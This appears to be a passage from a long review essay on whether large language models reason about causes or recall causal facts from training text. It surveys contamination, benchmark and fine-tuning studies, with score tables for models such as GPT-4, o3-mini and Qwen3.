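In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. One question is which variables a researcher must leave out when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, and the model can also answer that the data can't determine the effect. The data can't determine the average effect without further assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The subsidy can seem to be enough because it affects erosion only through irrigation.

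Every model could work out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. It was much harder for them to decide whether the graph and the data were enough to answer the question, and the most common reasoning error was claiming that an unanswerable question could be answered. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. They were also overconfident about their estimates. The true value fell outside their 95% intervals too often, usually because the estimate was accurate but the interval was too narrow.

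Leban and colleagues ran each exam three times. These are results from the harder one, for tasks with a definite right answer:

| Model | Pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 91% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 91% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 78% | 62% |

OpenAI's models have continued to improve, since GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 21 points higher than GPT-5.5's. But GPT-5.5 found the right answer at least once almost as often. Most of the difference is in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra was right all three times on 87% of the tasks, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Lucky guesses inflate the "at least once" figures, because three random guesses at a yes-or-no question have an 88% chance of including a right answer. They have only about a 13% chance of all being right,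 though, so GPT-5.5 can't have been guessing on most of the tasks.

A model's score can also change for reasons unrelated to causal ability. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69% of the comparable tasks on the easier exam, 16 percentage points less than on the harder one. Safety filters had blocked some of its answers on the easier exam, whereas Leban and colleagues removed problems that had triggered a refusal before giving the harder exam.

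## Studies that trace causal answers to training text

Outsiders can't search GPT-4's training data, but some developers publish theirs. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) used OLMo and BLOOM, two models with open training data, to see how far a model's correct causal answers depend on its training text. OLMo was trained on a collection of text called Dolma, and BLOOM on one called ROOTS. The versions they tested have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

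### Counting causal statements

In the study's 2024 preprint, *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, the researchers searched the training text for 21 phrasings of each causal relation, such as "A causes B" and "B is a result of A". They found 13,652 statements in Dolma that smoking causes lung cancer, and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. The counts are a little noisy because one phrasing, "A is impacted by B", reverses cause and effect. A looser search, for the two terms in order with a causal verb between them, produced worse errors. It counted a passage about types of lung cancer, followed by "The causes of lung cancer can be smoking", as a statement that lung cancer causes smoking.

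The researchers then asked the models about each pair in both directions and grouped the relations by how often they appeared in the training text. The pairs came from ConceptNet, CauseNet (a database of causal claims collected from the web) and six causal graphs on subjects such as diabetes and Arctic sea ice.

Accuracy generally rose with frequency. For OLMo on CauseNet, the rank correlation between the two was 0.95, so groups with more mentions almost always had higher accuracy. The ordinary correlation was only 0.38, so accuracy did not rise in proportion to the number of mentions. Both figures use group averages, which hide how much the results varied within each group. BLOOM's results are hard to interpret because its overall accuracy was no better than guessing, at 50% on the ConceptNet pairs and 51% on the CauseNet pairs. OLMo's was 71% on both.

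A model that could reason might also show a correlation like this. People tend to write most about obvious relations, and such a model would probably find those easier.

### Invented causal relations

Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between imaginary things, with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", to separate the effect of repetition from that of obviousness. They inserted statements of each relation into ordinary documents from Dolma 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and fine-tuned OLMo on the resulting text. Its accuracy rose with every increase. When they kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 that reversed or denied it, OLMo became less likely to confirm the correct relation. That is reasonable, since 1,000 statements on each side give no reason to prefer either.

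This experiment supports part of the CCF conjecture, which is that correct causal answers come only from repeating statements in the training text. It shows that a model is more likely to answer correctly when a statement appears more often in its training text. But it can't show that correct answers come only from recall, because its questions couldn't be answered any other way. Nobody could work out what a blaonge causes without being told. How often a fact appears in training text also can't explain GPT-4's success on the questions about Quabs and Blaongs in *Causal Parrots*, because those questions supply the facts.

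Another of their experiments suggests that models do more than look up the most common statement. GPT-4o wrote scenarios in which a familiar causal relation would or would not hold. For example, soaking in a hot spring is usually relaxing, but not if the water is much too hot. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 88% of a set of true relations from CauseNet when given no scenario, 95% when given scenarios in which they would hold, and 14% when given scenarios in which they would not. OLMo's figures were 89%, 99% and 62%, so it often gave the usual answer even when the scenario made that answer wrong.

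The frequency results compare one model's answers to different questions, while the conjecture about GPT-4 concerns two models. Feng and colleagues also found that larger versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 tended to do better than smaller ones, and suggest that larger models memorize more. If so, GPT-4 could have recalled more causal facts than GPT-3 without any fine-tuning on causal questions, even if both were trained on the same text. But size isn't the only factor, since the smallest Llama 3 sometimes did better than the largest Llama 2.

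The evidence is mixed on whether models can infer causal facts that their training text only implies. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) used synthetic statements about when and where events happened, and counterfactual statements about what would have happened otherwise. Models could use the times and places to infer that one event had not caused another, but they struggled to infer causation from the counterfactuals, and larger models did no better. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* reports a better result for models fine-tuned on descriptions of an invented world with a known causal graph. These models learned individual causal mechanisms and could apply them when the distribution of cases changed.

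### Whether GPT models had memorized the cause-effect pairs

Even when the training data are secret, researchers can test whether a model can reproduce a data set. Kıcıman and colleagues did this for the Tübingen pairs. They gave the model a description of the data set, some completed rows, and each row's number and two variable names. The model had to fill in the source of the data and the direction of causation.

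GPT-4 filled in 61% of the missing entries correctly and got 25% of the rows completely right, compared with 58% and 19% for GPT-3.5. Kıcıman and colleagues concluded that the data set was certainly in the models' training data.

The 61% figure probably overstates how much GPT-4 had memorized. Given both figures, GPT-4 must have got exactly one of the two entries right in about 72% of the rows. In most of these, it probably gave the right direction, which it could have guessed or known from general knowledge, but failed to name the source. The 25% figure is a better measure of verbatim memory, although a model could remember the direction but not the source.

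GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar memorization results, so memorizing the data set is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. The large jump on these pairs came with an earlier model, text-davinci-002, for which Kıcıman and colleagues report no memorization results.

Their nerve-pain pairs are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to have memorized at least part of a file containing that data set, while GPT-4 showed no sign of it. Yet with the same prompt, GPT-4 got 96% of the pairs right and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 86%. Memorizing the file therefore can't explain GPT-4's lead, though GPT-4 could have learned the same medical facts elsewhere.

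Kıcıman and colleagues describe a model's chance of success on a causal question as a product:

P(D) × P(Y | D)

P(D) is the probability that the model has memorized the relevant relation, and P(Y | D) is the probability that it can then use what it memorized to answer correctly. If a benchmark is in the training data, P(D) is close to 1 and the score measures only P(Y | D). The same model could do much worse on relations that few people have written about. The formula leaves out relations that a model infers without having memorized them, so it can't show whether models make such inferences.

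### Questions newer than the models

Another approach is to compare a model's performance on data sets from before and after its training data were collected. Li and Flanigan (2023) did this in *Task Contamination* with GPT-3 models and several open models. They found that the models did better on the older data sets, even after allowing for differences in difficulty. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. The tasks were not specifically causal, and the advantage on older data sets could come from training on similar examples or from having seen the test items.

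The results for causal questions are less consistent. Feng and colleagues cite a finding by Romanou and others that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between real events after January 2022 than on those between earlier events. But Kıcıman and colleagues found no such drop when they asked GPT-4 to reconstruct a causal graph about COVID-19. The graph was published in February 2022, after most of GPT-4's training data ends, and GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.73 on it, compared with 0.65 on part of the older nerve-pain graph. The two graphs may not be equally difficult, and the newer one draws on older medical knowledge.

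Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a larger test, CausalProbe-2024, from BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested end between September 2021 and August 2023. Each question comes with a short passage of background and asks for a cause or an effect. The hard version includes false causal claims as wrong answers. The table compares the scores, in percent, with those on three other sets of causal questions:

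| Test | Source of the text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | From before 2011 | 75 | 94 | 95 | 99 |
| e-CARE | From before 2020 | 68 | 78 | 81 | 86 |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 62 | 72 | 73 | 76 |
| CausalProbe, hard | News from 2024 | 57 | 65 | 67 | 69 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 99% on COPA but only 76% and 69% on the two versions of CausalProbe. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the text being new and conclude that language models only retrieve causal knowledge.

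Their scores don't establish this. The two versions of CausalProbe use the same, equally new articles, yet every model did five to seven points worse on the hard one, so question design clearly affects scores. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, which contradicts Chi and colleagues' statement that scores fall steadily as the text gets newer. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions and answers for both versions in the table, and any mistakes in its answers would lower the scores of models that answered correctly.

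They also used a statistical test to check that the models had not seen the articles, but they seem to have interpreted the result backwards. The test looks at the least predictable words in a text, which a model usually predicts better if it has trained on that text. Both Llama models predicted these words better in CausalProbe than in the older sets, which would normally suggest that the models were more familiar with CausalProbe. They probably did better because its passages are longer or more conventional. The publication dates are much better evidence that the articles were new to the models.

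A cleaner test would use old and new events of similar difficulty, with questions written the same way. Even then, a drop in performance on the new events would show that models rely on what they know about the world, but not that they cannot reason from premises in the prompt.

### Planting a test in the training data

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to deliberately add test problems to a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text and between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with written solutions.

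Up to 10 copies had little effect on the scores. At around 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics from them. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern, because it also did well on the chain questions in *Causal Parrots* that use new words. But models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, and a larger model might learn something more general from the same problems.

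Training on a test can also make a model better at predicting the test's text while barely changing its score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the uncontaminated models, much as OpenAI did to predict GPT-4's loss, and estimated how well such models could predict the MATH solutions with unlimited computing power. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test predicted the solutions better than that limit, although their scores had barely changed. So even if OpenAI found the *Causal Parrots* questions in GPT-4's training data, that alone would not show that the questions had raised its score.

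Later training can weaken the effect. Training on more fresh text reduced it. After fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test solutions predicted them better, but models that had seen more copies predicted them worse, apparently because they had forgotten some of what they had memorized.

The effect also depends on the length of the answer, because a model that recites a solution can go wrong at every token. In the simplest case, the probability of reciting T tokens without a mistake is roughly

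P(T) ≈ e<sup>−ET</sup>

where E is the error per token that remains however far into the solution the model gets. If E is 0.01, the model recites a solution of 100 tokens correctly about 37% of the time, but one of 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. With enough copies, E falls almost to zero and the model can become more certain as it goes along, so it can recite even long solutions.

Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, makes long recitations much harder. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, length made almost no difference to heavily contaminated models. At temperature 1, the largest model, trained on 316 copies, lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of about 400.

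Most of the causal tests that compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 ask for a "yes", a "no" or a choice between two directions. These answers are so short that their length gives almost no protection against memorization. Having few copies of the questions in circulation may protect the tests more, since the questions in *Causal Parrots* had appeared in only one workshop paper and its code, and 10 copies of MATH helped the small models only a little. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. GPT-4 is far larger than any model they trained, so their threshold of about 100 copies may not apply to it.

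## Experiments that fine-tune models on causal tasks

Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 their own questions and based their conjecture on the answers. They then described other researchers' results on the Corr2Cause benchmark as consistent with the conjecture. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built Corr2Cause in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* to test whether a model can work out causes from correlations alone. The variables are letters, so knowing about smoking or vaccines doesn't help. Jin, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 and other models on the benchmark.

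### How Corr2Cause works

Each question states which variables correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim, and the model has to judge whether the claim follows. The question also states that the variables form a closed system, so nothing outside it affects them. The answer key also assumes that two variables are independent only if the causal graph makes them so, and not because two effects happen to cancel out. Given these assumptions, correlations can sometimes establish causes, so the task doesn't conflict with the theorem about Pearl's hierarchy.

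Suppose that A correlates with C and B correlates with C, but A and B are independent. For example, A could be eating junk food, B watching television and C obesity. There can be no arrow between A and B, and C must be connected to both. That leaves four possible graphs:

| Graph | Do A and B correlate? | Do they correlate when C is held fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | Yes | No |
| B → C → A | Yes | No |
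| A ← C → B | Yes | No |
| A → C ← B | No | Yes |

Only the last graph makes A and B independent, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. (One of the paper's figures prints the valid claim as "A directly causes B", which must be a slip.)

Suppose instead that A and B correlate but become independent when C is held fixed. The first three graphs all fit this pattern, but A causes C in only one of them, so the same claim is now invalid, although it could still be true.

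Jin and colleagues automated this reasoning. They generated all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables, worked out which variables each graph makes independent, and grouped the graphs that imply the same independences. For each pair of variables, they wrote claims about direct causes, indirect causes, common causes and common effects, and they counted a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph in the group. This produced more than 200,000 questions. With only two variables, no claim is valid, because a correlation between A and B is consistent with A causing B or B causing A.

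### Scores before fine-tuning

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a program that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score as their main measure. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of valid claims to which it answers "yes", and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

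A program that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0. One that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1523, so its F1 is 2 × 0.1523 / 1.1523 = 0.264, or 26.4 on the paper's 100-point scale.

Davinci, the largest GPT-3, scored 27.82 and GPT-4 scored 29.08. Neither did much better than always answering "yes", which is what Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, did. The best of the 17 models, with 33.38, was BART MNLI, a small model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

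Davinci and GPT-4 got their similar scores in different ways. Their precision and recall imply that Davinci answered "yes" to 87% of the valid claims and 78% of the invalid ones, while GPT-4 did so for 48% and 32%. GPT-4 therefore separated valid from invalid claims somewhat better, but probably not by reasoning about graphs. It answered "no" to every claim of direct causation and "yes" to most claims about common effects. About a third of claims about common effects are valid, a larger share than for any other kind. Among these claims, GPT-4 accepted a larger share of the invalid ones than of the valid ones.

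Better prompting made little difference at the time. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples, told it that it was an expert in causal inference and asked it to think step by step. Its F1 rose from 21.69 to 25.44, still below the score for always answering "yes".

### Scores after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models on the training questions, which number more than 200,000. They tested the fine-tuned models on the original test set and on two altered versions of it. In one version, they reworded the claims, for example by changing "directly causes" to "directly affects". In the other, they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the right answers. These are the F1 scores of four of the models:

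| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.30 | 60.32 | 43.95 |
| LLaMA 7B | 91.98 | 56.41 | 53.92 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |

Fine-tuning raised Davinci's score by almost 58 points, but renaming the variables lowered it by 39. All 17 models lost at least 26 points on the renamed version. They had not learned to solve the problem in general, since new variable names would then have barely affected their scores. But the models did keep part of what they had learned. Even the lowest score on the altered tests, 31.50, is above the 26.4 for always answering "yes".

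RoBERTa had probably earned some of the lost points by relying on verbal cues. Jin and colleagues found that certain phrases, such as "a cause for", appear mostly in invalid claims. That phrase occurs only in claims about indirect causes, which gave RoBERTa the most trouble after the renaming. It recognized at least 94% of the valid claims of this kind on the original test, but with the new letters it recognized 30% of those in one wording and 18% of those in the other.

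The letters may contain an even simpler cue. When Jin and colleagues generated the graphs, they allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. Unless they shuffled the letters afterwards, which they don't mention, a claim that a later letter causes an earlier one can never be valid. A model could learn to reject all such claims without reading the premises, and reversing the alphabet would make this rule fail. The letter chains in *Causal Parrots* have much the same flaw.

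### What the result implies about GPT-4

The experiment supports part of what Zečević and colleagues suggest. Fine-tuning raised a very poor score on a causal test to a very good one, but much of the gain disappeared after changes that should not matter. A large improvement on a causal benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to reason about causes.

These results are much weaker evidence about how OpenAI made GPT-4. The fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 85.52 and GPT-4 scored 29.08. Even on the renamed questions, where the fine-tuned GPT-3 did badly, it scored 18 points higher than GPT-4 did on the original ones. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on many questions of this kind, GPT-4 should have done far better. OpenAI almost certainly had not trained it on Corr2Cause itself, because Jin and colleagues tested the version available in April 2023, before they published the benchmark.

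Zečević and colleagues could reply that they meant fine-tuning on their own questions, about physics and chains of causes, and that such training would not help with Corr2Cause. They may be right, but then we can't tell from GPT-4's low score on Corr2Cause whether the model had that training.

How the fine-tuned models failed is more relevant. If the functional reading is right, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3 should get worse in similar ways when the questions change. Davinci's F1 on Corr2Cause fell by almost half when the letters changed, while GPT-4 did only a little worse in *Causal Parrots* when words replaced the letters in the chains. This seems to be evidence against the functional reading, but chain questions are much easier than Corr2Cause, and a model may learn a simple rule more thoroughly than a complicated one.

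### Training on chains of causes

An experiment on chains themselves suggests that this is what happens. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) trained a small transformer on examples of transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, using chains of length at most 6. It then tested the model on longer chains, including some with some links randomly reversed, so that one end need not affect the other.

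On chains of length 7 to 12, the small model matched or outperformed GPT-4. At lengths 14 and 15, its accuracy fell to 85% on ordinary chains and 78% on those with reversed links, still well above Google's Gemini Pro and Microsoft's Phi-3. It also remained accurate when the researchers gave the variables new and longer names, a change similar to the one that had worsened the performance of the models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause.

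Training on chain questions can therefore teach a model a rule that works for new names and longer chains. A GPT-3 fine-tuned on such questions might have handled Quabs and Blaongs as well as GPT-4 did, so GPT-4's success with invented words doesn't refute the functional reading. The evidence is indirect, because the small model learned from scratch, while GPT-3 would have started with what it learned in pretraining. Two models can also get similar scores by different methods.

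The difference between the two experiments probably has to do with the tasks. Answering a chain question requires applying the same rule several times, while answering a Corr2Cause question requires finding all the graphs that fit a list of facts and checking the claim against each. The models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned also had to give a verdict without writing out any steps.

### Prompts that follow the PC algorithm

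There is a standard procedure for problems like those in Corr2Cause, the PC algorithm, which is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It has four steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, either outright or when other variables are held fixed.
3. Look for unlinked variables X and Y that are both linked to Z. If X and Y are independent without holding Z fixed, point both links at Z.
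4. Give the remaining links a direction wherever the other direction would create a cycle or a pattern that step 3 should already have found.

In the three-variable example above, step 2 removes the link between A and B. A and B are independent without holding C fixed, so step 3 points both remaining links at C. This gives A → C ← B, the same answer as before.

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) turned the algorithm into eight questions, each with its own worked examples. They asked a model one question at a time, including the earlier answers needed for each new question. The last question is whether the claim holds in the resulting graph.

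Taking the models through the PC algorithm improved the F1 score of all five models tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, compared with five ordinary ways of prompting. The F1 of Google's PaLM 2 rose from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64. It was close to perfect on problems with up to four variables and made more mistakes with five or six. Just telling the models to use the algorithm did not work as well.

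PaLM 2's score also did not fall when Sgouritsa and colleagues renamed the variables in the worked examples but not in the test questions, and it fell only slightly when they reworded the examples. They did not use Jin and colleagues' altered test sets, but in both studies the examples a model learns from differ from the questions it has to answer. PaLM 2 also solved two problems about everyday things, although all its worked examples used letters.

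PaLM 2 could therefore carry out most of the steps without any fine-tuning. It lacked a method, or the tendency to follow one, and the prompt supplied that. Its score of 64 is not comparable with GPT-4's 29, because Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 no method and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". GPT-4 might have scored higher with more guidance.

### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these do much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They first used a single prompt that named the PC algorithm and briefly listed its steps, without worked examples. They then divided the work into four prompts, with a program that passed the results from one to the next. The table compares their scores with the earlier ones:

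| Model | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Plain question | 29.1 |
| PaLM 2 | Eight questions with worked examples | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One prompt listing the steps | 64.6 |
| o3-mini | One prompt listing the steps | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | Four prompts | 83.8 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | Fine-tuned on Corr2Cause | 85.5 |

With four prompts, o3-mini almost matched the fine-tuned GPT-3, even though the researchers didn't train it on the benchmark. It also produced the graph before judging the claim, so readers can see where it went wrong. It found the right links almost perfectly and made most of its mistakes when judging the claim.

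Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also looked at how an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, fails at the step that removes links. A single statement that two variables are independent is enough to remove the link between them, but Llama often needed several. The pairs it got right had an average of 4.1 such statements, and the pairs it got wrong had 2.9. It seems to have responded partly to how often the point appeared in the prompt. A version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output made no mistakes on these problems and typically went back over each link before deciding. But the researchers had chosen about 100 problems on which the ordinary model failed, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

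Kadziolka (2025), in the longer thesis version of *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, found that ordinary models, including some from the GPT-4 series, got much worse at this step as the graphs grew. This happened even when they were prompted to reason step by step, explore several lines of thought or check their own work.

The 2023 finding that released models do little better than chance on Corr2Cause therefore no longer holds for large reasoning models, at least when the prompt lists the steps. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher, since they did well on CausalDS.

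The finding still roughly holds for small open models. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports Corr2Cause scores between 22 and 35 for five Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored about the same in 2023.

It is less clear whether reasoning models also fail when the wording or the letters change, because Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not test them on such questions. The models were not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause's training set, so they are less likely to have relied on its cues. But the benchmark had been public for more than a year before either model came out, so developers could have included it in the training data.

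### Training on a wider range of causal questions

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one kind of question in one fixed wording. Dai and colleagues instead generated about 66,600 training examples covering 18 kinds of causal question from all three of Pearl's levels. Some examples use symbols, some are computer programs and some are stories. A model can answer some questions about interventions and counterfactuals correctly with a simpler calculation than the question calls for, such as subtracting two observed probabilities to find the effect of an intervention. Dai and colleagues reduced such cases from 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions to 38%.

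They fine-tuned three models on these examples and tested them on seven existing benchmarks, one of which was Corr2Cause. None of the training examples came from Corr2Cause, but all three models improved on it:

| Model | Corr2Cause score as released | After fine-tuning on other causal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.0 | 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 22.4 | 35.4 |

Fine-tuning can therefore teach something about causal inference that transfers to a different kind of problem. The gains of 10 to 15 points are far smaller than the 58 points Davinci gained from training on Corr2Cause itself, but they are better evidence of a general skill.

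For comparison, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on a narrower dataset made from CLadder questions. Qwen3 4B's CLadder score rose from 71 to 82, but its score on counterfactual questions about programs and mathematics fell from 59 to 32, and its Corr2Cause score hardly changed. Someone who looked only at CLadder would have concluded that the model had improved at causal reasoning.

Training on more varied examples also helped within their own data. When they trained Qwen3 4B on only one of the three formats, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that format and by about 8 on the other two. Spreading the same number of examples over all the formats and levels raised accuracy by about 24 points on average.

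Fine-tuning also moved Qwen3 4B ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers did not fine-tune. On new questions of the 18 kinds in the training data, Qwen3 4B rose from 24% to 51%, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 46%. As with GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Corr2Cause, a model fine-tuned on the task beat one that is probably better at most other tasks.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

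The experiments so far mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers, sometimes along with reasoning written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Several groups have compared the two methods on causal tasks, and reinforcement learning usually transfers better.

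Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, used short computer programs with a hidden number. In one program, this number, r, is between 2 and 8. If the input x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is less than 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose the program returned −6 for x = 10. What would it have returned for x = 20? To answer, one first works out that r was 4, because r − 10 = −6, then keeps r at 4 and changes x to 20, which gives 24.

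The first step, inferring the hidden number r, makes this a real counterfactual question. If the question gave r, one could answer it by running the program again with a different input. Vashishtha and colleagues found that strong models such as o4-mini did much worse when they had to infer r than when they were told it.

They trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple "if" conditions, then tested them on other kinds of programs. The table shows how often the model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right set of answers, in percent:

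| Test programs | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditions, as in training | 14 | 59 | 68 |
| Longer conditions | 28 | 42 | 58 |
| Several hidden numbers | 18 | 23 | 36 |
| "While" loops | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning more than quadrupled the score on familiar programs but barely raised it on programs with a different structure. Reinforcement learning did better on every test. It also improved the models' answers to word problems about topics like office parties and fundraisers, while supervised fine-tuning did not.

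The transfer still had limits. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 8% of the loop problems. Its written reasoning suggests that it usually had the right plan but made mistakes in the calculations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did much better on familiar programs after supervised fine-tuning (44%) than after reinforcement learning (20%).

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, found a larger difference. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to calculate seven causal quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment, and tested it on a benchmark called CaLM. It scored 51% after a short introductory round of training, 70% after further supervised fine-tuning and 93.5% after the best form of reinforcement learning.

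The questions normally name the quantity to calculate. When Chen and colleagues removed this hint and reworded the questions, the score of the model trained with supervised fine-tuning fell by 31 points, to 39.5%. The scores of the two models trained with reinforcement learning on their own attempts fell by an average of only 3 points. The supervised model had apparently learned which formula goes with which name, but often failed to identify the right formula from the rest of the question.

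Chen and colleagues' comparison with larger models is less reliable. OpenAI's o3 scored 55%, far below the small trained model, but they had generated the small model's training data by the same method as the benchmark, and they required exact numerical answers in a set format. They also report only 6% for Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, whereas Dai and colleagues report 59% on CaLM for the version with 4 billion. The two studies must have used different questions or marked them differently, because the larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse. Some of the low scores may reflect the format more than the models' causal ability.

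Reinforcement learning does not always help. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in causal graphs with ten variables. On questions about observations and interventions, the two larger models did better with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. They also did better with it on questions from a different level of Pearl's hierarchy than the one they trained on. But models trained on counterfactual questions answered such questions better after supervised fine-tuning.

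Reinforcement learning failed to teach the smallest model to work through the problems step by step. Before training, the model attempted this but rarely succeeded, and afterward it just gave an answer. Reinforcement learning can only reward a successful attempt if the model sometimes makes one, so it works poorly when the model starts out with too little skill.

In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues also had the supervised models answer directly, while the models trained with reinforcement learning could reason first. Some of the difference in performance therefore comes from writing out the steps. The largest model did better when it reasoned without fine-tuning than when it answered directly after supervised fine-tuning.

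These differences make the functional reading harder to test. How well a fine-tuned GPT-3 would handle unfamiliar causal questions depends on the training method, the variety of the training questions and whether it could reason before answering. If GPT-4 does well on unfamiliar questions, this would suggest that it differs from a GPT-3 given the narrow fine-tuning that Jin and colleagues used, but not from one given broad training or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes for GPT-4 relied on people's ratings of its answers, whereas the models in these experiments learned from answers that a program had checked. We therefore can't assume that both kinds of training had the same effect on causal questions.

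## Comparing older and newer models after the same fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether training on similar tasks explains a gap between models, even without knowing how the developers trained them. They fine-tune every model on the same large set of task data and compare the scores again. If GPT-4 beat GPT-3 on causal questions because OpenAI had trained it on similar ones, most of its lead should disappear after researchers fine-tune both models on many such questions.

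Nobody seems to have compared GPT-3 and GPT-4 on causal questions after the same fine-tuning. But in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave 56 other models the same fine-tuning and found that it almost eliminated the newer models' advantage over the older ones.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it. Developers do it in several ways. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 teams included instruction data in pretraining, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixes of pretraining data after extensive trials on benchmarks.

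*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. It scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier to predict those scores for the rest of the collection, and uses the predictions to decide which documents to keep. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so a developer could use this method to aim pretraining at a test without including much of the test itself.

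### The comparison of 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of training around then. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results. They tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

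Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so a simple comparison of averages would be misleading. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, and then fitted this equation:

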